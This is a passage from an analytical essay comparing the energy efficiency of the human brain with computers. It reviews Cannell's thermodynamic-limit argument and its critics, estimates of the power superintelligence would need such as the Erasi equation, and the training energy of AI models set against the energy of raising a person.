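particles. Cannell's own calculation, which also allows for errors by individual particles, gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication needs 10,000 eV. He puts the minimum for all the brain's synapses at 0.1 to 1 watt.

Together, the wires and synapses need between a fraction of a watt and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, and so concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a device of its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and could do somewhat better, so he estimates that the human brain is a few orders of magnitude from the best device of any size.

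The result depends heavily on the precision of synapses. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles by a factor of four, so five-bit synapses would need only a 64th as many as eight-bit ones. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. He responds that the most precise synapses dominate the average, and that artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits to learn well. This is reasonable, but a 64-fold range is large for an estimate that is supposed to be good to a factor of ten.

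He also points out that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse passes on a signal, which agrees with his prediction. This supports his account of what a synapse does, though the brain could be using more ions than it needs.

### The replies

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, agrees that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but denies that the energy in the barrier must be wasted. The energy is still there when the computer erases the bit, and a suitable device could recover most of it. Only the Landauer minimum must become heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replied that all conventional computers and the brain dissipate the full amount.

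The synapse argument has a similar weakness, because nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them has 16 bits to erase, which needs no more than about 0.32 eV. At 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, the brain spends about 125,000 eV on each one. How wasteful this looks depends on the minimum one compares it with:

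| Assumed minimum for one operation | Energy | Brain's use as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.018 eV | About 7 million |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV | About 400,000 |
| Analogue 8-bit multiplication with 100,000 particles | 10,000 eV | About 12 |

The digital minimum gives a figure close to Yudkowsky's half a million, and the analogue minimum gives one close to Cannell's single order of magnitude. Yudkowsky and Cannell therefore disagree over which machine to compare the brain with, and needn't disagree much about the brain itself.

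Cannell dismissed the 0.32 eV figure as nonsense. A synapse also stores the strength of its connection and adjusts it as the brain learns, and he estimates that a digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Each transistor would use at least 1 eV, and the wires between them would use about ten times as much. His estimate may well be right for any circuit that people know how to build, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

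The longest argument was about wires. DaemonicSigil points out that a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, so there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. Cannell had already made an exception for light and for superconductors, which can carry signals with very little loss. He thinks optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times too large. He also expects superconducting wires to be impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil doubts that superconducting wires will stay impractical, since some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Future inventors might also find another method.

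The physicist Steven Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the tile model is wrong even for ordinary metal wires. He notes that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time. The wire's parts don't hold separate bits that they pass along, so there is nothing to erase at each step.

Byrnes instead attributes the large energy losses in chips' wires to the voltage they run at. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. A signal needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the electrical noise in a wire, but a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch dependably. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both, so the wires use about (500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000 times as much energy as the signal requires. For a wire at 500 millivolts, Byrnes's formula gives around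 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is also close to what real chips use, so the match that impressed Cannell doesn't favour Cannell's model over the standard one.

In principle, chipmakers could save most of this energy with switches that work at a few millivolts. Byrnes lists several candidates, including tiny mechanical contacts and components that raise the voltage just before each transistor. Laboratories have demonstrated some of them, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

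A contest on the forum LessWrong produced a counterexample from everyday engineering. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's analysis but couldn't assess it himself, announced the contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). One participant considered 100 metres of coaxial cable with a one-watt signal going in. About 0.09 watts comes out of the other end, and the rest becomes heat. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

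0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s × 10⁵ mm) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules. Cannell later regretted calling the bound fundamental and described it as a trade-off between energy and space. A coaxial cable saves energy by taking up more space, but it is far too thick to run between transistors on a chip.

Other participants questioned the synapse figures. One signal releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and moves thousands of ions, and the cell then has to pump them all back. A critic couldn't believe that this was within a factor of 1,000 of the best efficiency that physics allows. Cannell repeated that a synapse does far more than pass on a single bit. The critic replied that this didn't explain why the work needed so many particles.

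Another critic doubted that the brain's operations should count as useful output. Suppose a computer needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to simulate the particles in a container of gas. Nobody would say that the gas is performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Likewise, modeling every synapse may take much more computation than thinking requires. Cannell answered that one could say the same of a graphics chip running a badly written program, yet people still rate the chip by its operations per second. He treats how well the brain uses its operations as a question about its software. That distinction is consistent, but it means that even if he is entirely right about hardware, his argument doesn't show how much energy an intelligent machine needs.

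The contest also covered cooling. Cannell had calculated that a brain a tenth of its present width, using the same power, would reach nearly 1,200 kelvin. A critic objected that the formula assumes an object can lose heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and heat sinks cool chips. Cannell replied that he meant it only as a baseline without cooling, and that little else in his argument depended on it. The two agreed that running a computer colder doesn't gain much. At a tenth of the temperature, the Landauer minimum is a tenth as large, but a refrigerator on Earth needs at least nine times that smaller amount of energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature, so the total is no lower.

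### What the argument settled

Cannell accepted that he should have said the brain is near the limit for "conventional computation", the irreversible kind that brains and present chips do. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could eventually do better. He regards them as exotic because they are sensitive to noise and accumulate errors, and erasing those errors takes energy. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that physicists in his field mostly see logically reversible computing as a non-starter.

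DaemonicSigil later calculated that erasing a bit with high reliability can take energy on the order of kT, the scale of the Landauer limit. This counts against Cannell's belief that his 1 eV figure follows from any way of storing a bit. Gietelink Oldenziel divided an enlarged prize among four critics, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he writes that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he still finds Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He calls his judgement a layman's, and he awarded the prizes for new arguments without ruling on who was right. But anyone can check the cable calculation, and it seems to rule out a universal energy requirement per nanometre.

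Nobody settled how much more efficient than a brain a practical machine could be. The critics showed that physics leaves a lot of room for improvement, but they didn't offer a design that would achieve it. Cannell expected existing chip designs to gain less than another tenfold in energy efficiency, and so far this looks about right. Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator when he wrote, gets about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, so the B200 is about three times as efficient. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is a fair estimate of how far the brain is from the Landauer limit, but a poor guide to what engineers could build in the next decade.

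### Why brains need so little power

Cannell's explanation of why brains use so little energy is more convincing than his lower bound, because it relies on how much energy wires use in practice. A large network on a graphics chip keeps its connection strengths in separate memory, about 3 centimetres away. Cannell calculates that reading all of them once, for a network the size of a brain, would take about 3,000 joules. Reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power a brain uses. The brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there is only about one neuron for every 10,000 connections.

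Chips avoid most of this overhead by working on many inputs together. If a network layer takes in N numbers and puts out N numbers, processing one input takes about 2N² arithmetic operations and requires reading N² connection strengths, so the chip does only about two operations for each strength it reads. Processing N inputs together takes about 2N³ operations but still requires reading each strength only once. Chips of that period could do about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one number, so they came close to their rated efficiency only on large batches. A data centre with thousands of users can supply such batches, but a single mind that has to finish one thought before starting the next can't. For that kind of work, the brain's advantage could be much larger than the table of FLOP per joule suggests.

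Brains also save energy by being slow. A typical synapse passes a signal about once every two seconds, at a voltage of around 70 millivolts. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain as efficient as the real one would use 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. A fixed supply of energy can run a huge network slowly or a small one fast, and evolution seems to have favored the huge, slow network.

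### Intelligence per joule

FLOP per joule measures hardware rather than intelligence. Takahashi and Hayashi's measure, bits learned per joule, comes closer to measuring intelligence. Applying even a rough version of it to the brain gives a very different result from counting operations.

If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each stores roughly five bits, as Cannell estimates, it can hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Running it for thirty years at 20 watts takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules. Even if experience had filled every synapse, the brain would have learned about 26,000 bits per joule. The Landauer limit would allow about 3.4 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, roughly 10¹⁶ times as many. Counting operations instead of stored bits gave a gap of 7 million. The gap is much larger here because a brain carries out an enormous number of operations for each bit it retains, and it also spends energy on seeing, moving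 and staying alert, which this measure doesn't count.

A machine could therefore improve on the brain by learning more from each operation, even if its hardware were never better. Cannell expects limited room for improvement here too. He argues that the success of ever larger neural networks, which he predicted, shows that intelligence comes mostly from the amount of computation used in training. He admits that this argument is softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware, and the thermodynamics of wires and synapses doesn't apply to it.

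### Outcompeting people with less efficient machines

Byrnes spent a long time on the argument over wires, but he didn't think it mattered much for the risks of AI. In the prize thread, he considered a server that does the work of one human brain on 1,000 times the power. That is 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The server would have to use over 3,600 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

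A chip usually costs more to buy than to power. Carlsmith puts the price of a V100 at about $10,000, which is 29 cents an hour over four years of constant use. Its 300 watts of electricity cost 3 cents an hour. Halving the power needed for the same work would therefore cut the combined cost by only about 5%, whereas doubling the work done at the same price and power would halve the cost of each task.

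Efficiency per joule is also only one of many factors that can decide a competition. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* notes that birds may use fewer calories per mile than jet aircraft, but jets are faster and can carry more people. Another says that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on food, while data centres have neither constraint.

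The largest advantage of chips over brains may be speed. Cannell estimates that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, ran roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a brain during training, though it used an enormous amount of energy. Someone who has trained a model can also run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas each new human expert takes decades to grow up and learn. Cannell estimates that it took about 1,000 graphics chips of 2021 just to hold a brain-sized network in memory, but that those chips could then run 1,000 copies in parallel. Each copy would use far more energy than a person's brain, but that might not matter to someone who needed 1,000 experts within a day.

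Cannell accepts most of this. He agrees that energy won't be the tightest constraint on early human-level AI, and says he was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could become millions of times more efficient within days on the hardware it already had. He expects energy to matter more as the number of machines grows, and for robots, which have to carry their power supply. He puts the world's electricity production at under 5 terawatts. All of it could run about 250 million AI systems using 20 kilowatts each, or roughly one for every 32 people.

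## Calculations that superintelligence would need more power than the world has

Byrnes chose his figure of 20 kilowatts for the sake of argument. Other writers have tried to calculate how much power a machine as intelligent as a person would need, and some of their answers exceed the world's electricity supply. If those answers are right, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would need too much power to run on computers like today's. The answers depend almost entirely on how much computation each writer thinks a mind requires.

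### Krauss's 10 terawatts

In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts) at the efficiency of the time. That was within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. The brain needs about 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10¹² times as efficient to match it, or double their efficiency about 40 times. Krauss assumed three years per doubling, so he estimated that this would take 120 years. He also doubted that engineers could manage so many doublings without changing the way computers work.

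The 120 years is how long computers would take to match the brain's efficiency, but a computer could think without being that efficient. On Krauss's figures, a machine that ran on one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, would need only a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take about 13 doublings, or 40 years.

Krauss gives no source for the 10 terawatts. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had studied how to emulate brains on computers, worked backwards from it in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). He estimated that the world's computers used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would pay for

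10¹³ W ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁸ J) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

This is higher than most estimates of the brain's computation, and 400,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. The only comparable estimate Sandberg knew of treats the brain as having far more computing elements than neurons, possibly down to individual protein molecules. With the more efficient graphics chips of the time, 10 terawatts would power about 10²² operations per second. One such chip would then have about 10⁻¹¹ of a brain's computing power, yet these chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, which Sandberg thought must take a larger share of a brain than that.

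He also disputed the three-year doubling time. At the 1.57 years he cites instead, 40 doublings take 63 years. Chips have improved at roughly that pace since. Nvidia's Titan X, which Sandberg mentions, performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, and the B200 performs about 90 times as many, though some of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic.

Sandberg's main objection is that a machine needn't simulate neurons to do a task. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and in that time a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer can sort the list in microseconds, and a 100-watt processor that took 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule. The person has to read, remember and compare the items using huge numbers of neurons, while the computer works on them directly. An estimate of the energy a computer needs for sorting would therefore be far too high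 if it were based on simulating a person's neurons.

The computation needed to simulate neurons depends on how much detail is included. The classic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, and a simpler one takes 13. A far lower estimate counts only the information a brain loses, at roughly one bit each time a neuron fires. Erasing that many bits at the Landauer limit would take less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and remarks that choosing a number of operations for the brain and then assigning an energy use to each can give any answer you want.

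According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a roadmap he co-wrote in 2008 estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. At the B200's rated efficiency, the lowest estimate would require about 440 watts, and the highest would require more power than Earth receives from the sun.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, base their estimate on a simulation that researchers had actually run. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

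E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power one human brain uses, assumed to be 12 watts. f is how many times as much power a computer needs to do what a brain does. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them.

To find f, they use the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than 8 hours to compute. From there the calculation goes as follows:

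1. A whole mouse brain has about 10⁸ neurons, ten times as many, so it would need 2.7 megawatts.
2. A human brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so it would need 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives the ratio of power used, which the paper prints as 9 × 10⁸.
4. The simulation runs about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 3 × 10⁴ and get f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

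The correction for speed is reasonable. If one computer takes 30,000 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, matching a living brain's speed would take roughly 30,000 such computers.

For s, they use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and people often imagine superintelligence as standing to us as we stand to apes. If the machine has to surpass one person, G is 1 and the result is

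12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W

If it has to surpass all of humanity together, G is 8 billion:

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

American power stations had a capacity of about 1.2 × 10¹² watts in 2022. The smaller result is 800 times that, and the larger is about 2% of the Sun's output.

The printed figure in step 3 is four times too high, since dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸. Correcting it lowers the results to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts. The smaller result is still 200 times American capacity, so the mistake hardly affects the argument.

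The brain's efficiency is the main theme of the paper, but it doesn't affect the result of the equation. Stiefel and Coggan divide by the brain's 12 watts to find f and then multiply by it again, which leaves the power of a simulated human brain running at full speed, 2.7 GW × 30,000 = 8.1 × 10¹³ W, times G and s. The result would be the same if brains ran on 1 watt or on 1,000.

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

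Applying that energy estimate to any superintelligence requires a further premise, which Stiefel and Coggan state explicitly. They hold that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out equally complex computations in the same time. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology. But a single neuron does complicated processing in its branches and internal chemistry, and they argue that a machine's components would need equally complex relationships between input and output. They say the much simpler "neurons" in artificial networks "will certainly not suffice". They also think that ingenious programs couldn't make up the difference, because such programs are neither robust nor flexible enough to count as intelligent.

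Nobody has built a machine with every human ability, so nobody can refute this outright by pointing to one. But the comparison with a cart is weak. The mechanical work of pulling a cart is force times distance, whatever pulls it, while no known law fixes how much computation a diagnosis or a proof requires. Sandberg's example of sorting shows that two methods can reach the same answer with vastly different amounts of computation. A neuron also has to grow, repair itself and stay alive, so some of the chemistry in a detailed simulation probably serves those purposes and contributes little to thought.

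The premise also makes the estimated energy use of superintelligence depend on how detailed the simulation is. Stiefel and Coggan call their value of f a lower bound because Blue Brain left out many processes, including much of what happens when a brain learns. Including them would have increased the simulation's energy use and raised the estimate for superintelligence, although nothing about brains or AI would have changed.

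The paper's figure for the Blue Brain simulation is 1,460 teraFLOP/s (1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for over 8 hours per simulated second. Scaled up to a human brain running in real time, this implies about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, which is 400 times a level that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed.

Stiefel and Coggan concede that a machine without exact biological detail might use a thousandth of the energy, but they say this would reduce the problem without solving it. That is true for a machine that has to surpass eight billion people. For one that has to surpass a single person, the published figure falls to 0.97 terawatts, which is below American generating capacity, and the corrected figure falls to 0.24 terawatts, a fifth of that capacity. Nobody would willingly use that much electricity for one mind, but these results contradict their claim that any reasonable assumptions give a figure orders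 of magnitude above what a large industrial country uses.

Their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further, saying that energy use "will prevent" superintelligence on present-day chips. The published version calls it highly unlikely in the foreseeable future but allows that computers built on biological principles might succeed.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) uses the same premise more cautiously. It assumes that a human-level AI aboard a space probe would use as much power as simulating a brain, which it estimates at between 1 megawatt and 100 gigawatts. The paper makes this assumption because it is uncertain how such an AI would be built. An engineer sizing a spacecraft's power supply has good reason to plan for high power use, but this doesn't show that the AI couldn't run on less.

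### Replacing the simulation with a server

Suppose one AI server with eight B200 chips could do the intellectual work of one person. The chips draw 8 kilowatts. In the previous generation of Nvidia's servers, the whole machine could draw twice as much power as its chips, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). At that ratio, the server would need about 16 kilowatts, and f would fall from 2.7 × 10¹³ to about 1,300.

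| What sets the price of one mind | One person's work | Three times one person | Three times eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, as published | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Simulation, division corrected | 8.1 × 10¹³ W | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| Corrected, with the thousandfold saving | 8.1 × 10¹⁰ W | 2.4 × 10¹¹ W | 1.9 × 10²¹ W |
| One AI server | 16,000 W | 48,000 W | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ W |

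A machine three times as capable as one person would then use 48 kilowatts, about as much as five people in the richest countries use for everything. In the last column, surpassing all of humanity would take roughly a hundred times the world's electricity supply even with servers, so the choice of G matters too.

A superintelligence probably wouldn't have to replace every human brain. People spend much of their time sleeping, eating and managing their own lives, and many work on the same problems. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, but their equation still multiplies by the number of people, G. With G at ten million, the server version needs 480 gigawatts, about 40% of American generating capacity. Servers also work on many requests at once. If each could do the work of a hundred people, matching eight billion people three times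 over would take 3.8 terawatts, about the world's whole electricity supply.

Power needs this large could still limit how much superintelligent work anyone could run. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, reaches a similar position from thermodynamics. He finds that physical law doesn't forbid an ordinary device that computes as much as a brain, but he expects that conventional digital computers would need a large amount of energy to go far beyond human performance.

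### Energy as one hurdle among ten

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI, make a narrower argument. They ask how likely transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) is by 2043. They define it as AI that does nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they set at $25 an hour. Extremely capable AI wouldn't count if it were too expensive to replace most workers.

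"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. It gives 60% to researchers finding the right algorithms, 40% to machines learning faster than people do, and 60% to cheap and capable robots. Other conditions are that regulation, war, pandemics and economic depression don't derail progress. Bringing the cost of running the AI below $25 an hour gets 16%, the lowest of the ten, and building enough chips and power stations gets 46%. Multiplying the ten estimates gives a 0.4% chance that all the conditions are met.

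Even if the conditions on cost and on the supply of chips and power were certain to be met, the product of the paper's probabilities would be only about 5%. Someone could therefore reject all of the paper's claims about energy and still accept much of its scepticism about 2043.

Their estimate assumes that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, five orders of magnitude more than the more usual 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶. They add three orders of magnitude because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one real neuron. They add the other two because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they argue that it is computing whenever it "decides" whether to fire.

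An AGI that required 10²¹ FLOP/s would need about a million Nvidia H100 chips. These would draw more than a gigawatt, and the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. A hundred million such AGIs would use about 10¹⁷ watts, comparable to all the sunlight reaching Earth. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough, a single H100 could run an AGI on about 10 cents of electricity an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, however, allow for an AGI that needs less computation than the brain. They spread their probability for the computation it needs evenly over ten ranges, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more. They expect the cost of each operation to fall by a factor of ten to a hundred, so most of the 16% comes from cases where an AGI needs less than a thousandth of their figure for the brain. They are over 99% confident that if human-cost AGI arrives by 2043, it will be because it needs far less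 computation than a brain. They point out that an AI in a call centre doesn't need to run a sense of smell or athletic reflexes.

The even spread is the part of their estimate most open to challenge. They give only a 10% chance that AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less, while Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. By their own table, an AGI in that lowest range would almost certainly be cheap enough. Adopting Carlsmith's view would raise the probability of the cost step from 16% to at least about 50%, and the final figure from 0.4% to a little over 1%. They could reply that Carlsmith assumes the right software, and that the first AGIs may run on inefficient programs.

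### What the machines of 2026 can test

Krauss's calculation is the easiest to check, because computers of about the size he implied now exist. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips assembled by the company xAI could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is a quarter of the rate Sandberg derived from Krauss's figure, so by Krauss's reckoning the cluster would need 2.5 terawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of each server, it needs about 140 megawatts. The 25 nanojoules per operation behind this comparison was an average over all the world's computers, many of them old, so Krauss started from a figure far above what the best chips of 2015 needed.

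The Erasi equation should be tested on work that people find intellectually demanding. Bahi estimates that a coding agent uses 150 watt-hours per task. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports measurements for agents that ran engineering simulations using a model on a local machine. In twelve attempts at power-system tasks, the device used 42 to 102 watt-hours per attempt. Its average power was 25 to 34 watts, two to three times Stiefel and Coggan's figure for the brain. Failed attempts often used more energy than successful ones, in some conditions nearly three times as much, so the energy per finished task is higher than the energy per attempt. Even so, the device drew less than a trillionth of the power that a full-speed simulation of the engineer's brain would need.

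The measurements show that some skilled work takes vastly less computation than simulating the person who does it, but not that all of it does. Stiefel and Coggan explicitly refuse to count success in limited domains, including producing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. Their standard is a machine with the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. They also say that building a footpath, which involves spatial planning and handling several tools and materials, demanded more computation than any AI of 2023 could manage.

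They could still argue that only the abilities machines haven't yet shown need a brain's complexity. Nobody can measure the energy use of an ability that no machine has. But they would then have to explain why programming and engineering, which take people years to learn, need so little energy, while the remaining abilities must need many billions of times more. Krauss could respond differently, because he was writing partly about consciousness and a "truly self-aware machine", and finishing an engineering task doesn't show that an agent is aware.

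The evidence from 2026 is easier to reconcile with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for Bahi's coding task costs 1.5 cents. Even if the chips cost ten times as much as the electricity, the total is a tiny fraction of what a programmer would charge for two hours. Cost is therefore largely no longer an obstacle for this sort of work, and the reason is the one they thought most likely: AI that needs much less computation than they attribute to a brain. This makes their 16% estimate look too low. But the evidence has little bearing on robots or on jobs that people learn through years of practice, where most of their other doubts lie.

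Researchers still cite the Erasi equation, but for a more modest claim. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) use it as an estimate of the energy needed for "mimicking the human brain", which they put at orders of magnitude more than the United States' annual energy output. They also note that the Blue Brain Project has since disbanded. The equation is much better suited to this claim, since it measures the energy a detailed simulation would need. Chiel and colleagues argue for chips that work more like neurons, with sparse connections and signals sent only when something happens. They also say that current language models don't even attempt the "dynamical thinking" at which humans excel. If they are right, AI designers may still have to borrow more from the brain, but they could adopt its useful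 principles without simulating every cell.

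## The energy to raise a person and to train an AI model

People and AI models both have to learn before they can do useful work, and learning takes energy. Comparisons of their energy use often leave this out or count it for only one of them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained about this in an interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and many people mocked how he phrased it.

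### What Altman said

The Indian Express, the host newspaper, reports in *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026) that its executive director, Anant Goenka, asked Altman whether a single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as 1.5 iPhone battery charges. Altman replied that it was nowhere near that much. He said people unfairly compare the energy needed to train a model with the energy a human needs for "one inference query" (inference means running a trained model). Humans need training too, he argued, because "it takes like 20 years of life and all of the food you eat" before a person gets smart. He added that producing that person also took the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science.

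He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained ChatGPT uses to answer a question and the energy a human uses to answer the same question, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure. In the newspaper's opening summary, he instead compares ChatGPT's answer with everything a 20-year-old has ever consumed. That comparison would be as lopsided as the one he was complaining about, but it doesn't appear in the words the newspaper quotes from him.

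Altman's argument was about efficiency, but he also accepted that it is fair to worry about AI's total energy use, and said the world needs to move to nuclear, wind or solar power very quickly.

### Twenty years of food

A person who uses 100 watts from birth to the age of twenty needs

100 W × 175,000 hours ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh)

of food energy. This is about 2,000 kilocalories a day, a reasonable average over childhood and adolescence. Some of the people who replied to Altman online did the same sum and got 17 MWh.

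The blog post *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* estimates that training leading models of 2024 and 2025 took 50 to 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh), up to 77 times as much as GPT-3 needed. This implies about 1.3 GWh for GPT-3, equal to the energy in the food eaten over 74 childhoods. Each newer model would equal 2,900 to 5,700 childhoods.

A higher and better documented estimate exists for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies by 2.03 for the other hardware in the data centre and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then by about three-quarters because chips in training rarely run at full power:

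246 million h × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, about 17,700 times the energy needed to raise a person. The least certain input is the number of chip-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI and an assumption about how much more training Grok 4 had than Grok 3.

The largest runs of 2026 have probably used more energy. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the power such runs draw has grown 2.2-fold a year. The final run is also only part of the work. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing spending at each of three AI companies, with the rest going on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If energy use at xAI followed the same pattern, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh, equivalent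 to about 70,000 childhoods. The human figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out the energy used by parents, teachers and schools.

The energy needed to raise a person is much higher if it includes a share of all the energy their country uses. Epoch AI puts American energy use at 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year for 340 million people, which is 81 MWh per person, or a steady 9,200 watts.

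| What counts as the person's energy | Power | Over 20 years | Childhoods per GPT-3 training run | Childhoods per Grok 4 training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 3.5 MWh | 370 | 88,000 |
| Body | 100 W | 17.5 MWh | 74 | 17,700 |
| American food system | 1,500 W | 263 MWh | 5 | 1,200 |
| American society | 9,200 W | 1,620 MWh | 0.8 | 190 |

On the widest count, raising one American took more energy than training GPT-3. But the bottom row understates the models' energy use relative to a person's, because society's energy is mostly counted as raw fuel, while the training figures count electricity. A gas-fired power station loses more than half of its fuel's energy as heat. At 40% efficiency, generating Grok 4's electricity would have taken 775 GWh of gas, which raises the last figure from 190 to about 480.

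Inefficient hardware explains only part of the gap. By Carlsmith's central estimate, doing a brain's work for twenty years would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 160 times as many. Such a model does much more computation because it learns from a significant share of all the text on the internet, far more than any child could read.

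Raising a person takes a lot of energy, as Altman says, but training one leading model takes far more, whichever energy uses are counted. His argument therefore holds only if the model does the work of a great many people.

### One training run and many copies

The energy used to raise a person or train an AI model can be spread over all the work they go on to do, much as accountants amortise a one-off cost. Copying a trained model takes almost no energy, so one training run can serve many copies, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

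Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model with Grok 4's training energy served that many people, each user's share would be 310 watt-hours, about what a human body uses in three hours. With 17,700 users, each share would equal the energy in all the food a person eats during childhood.

Counting users somewhat overstates the model's efficiency, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week gets far less than a trained adult's services. Hours of work are a better unit. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. The 17.5 MWh of childhood food adds about 220 watt-hours to each of those hours, roughly twice what the body uses during the hour itself. Grok 4's training took as much energy as childhood food adds to 1.4 billion hours of work. To match that with a billion users, the model would have to do 1.4 hours of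 human work for each of them before it was retired, or nearly six hours if development took four times as much energy as the final run. That seems easy for a widely used model to achieve, even if many conversations save nobody any time.

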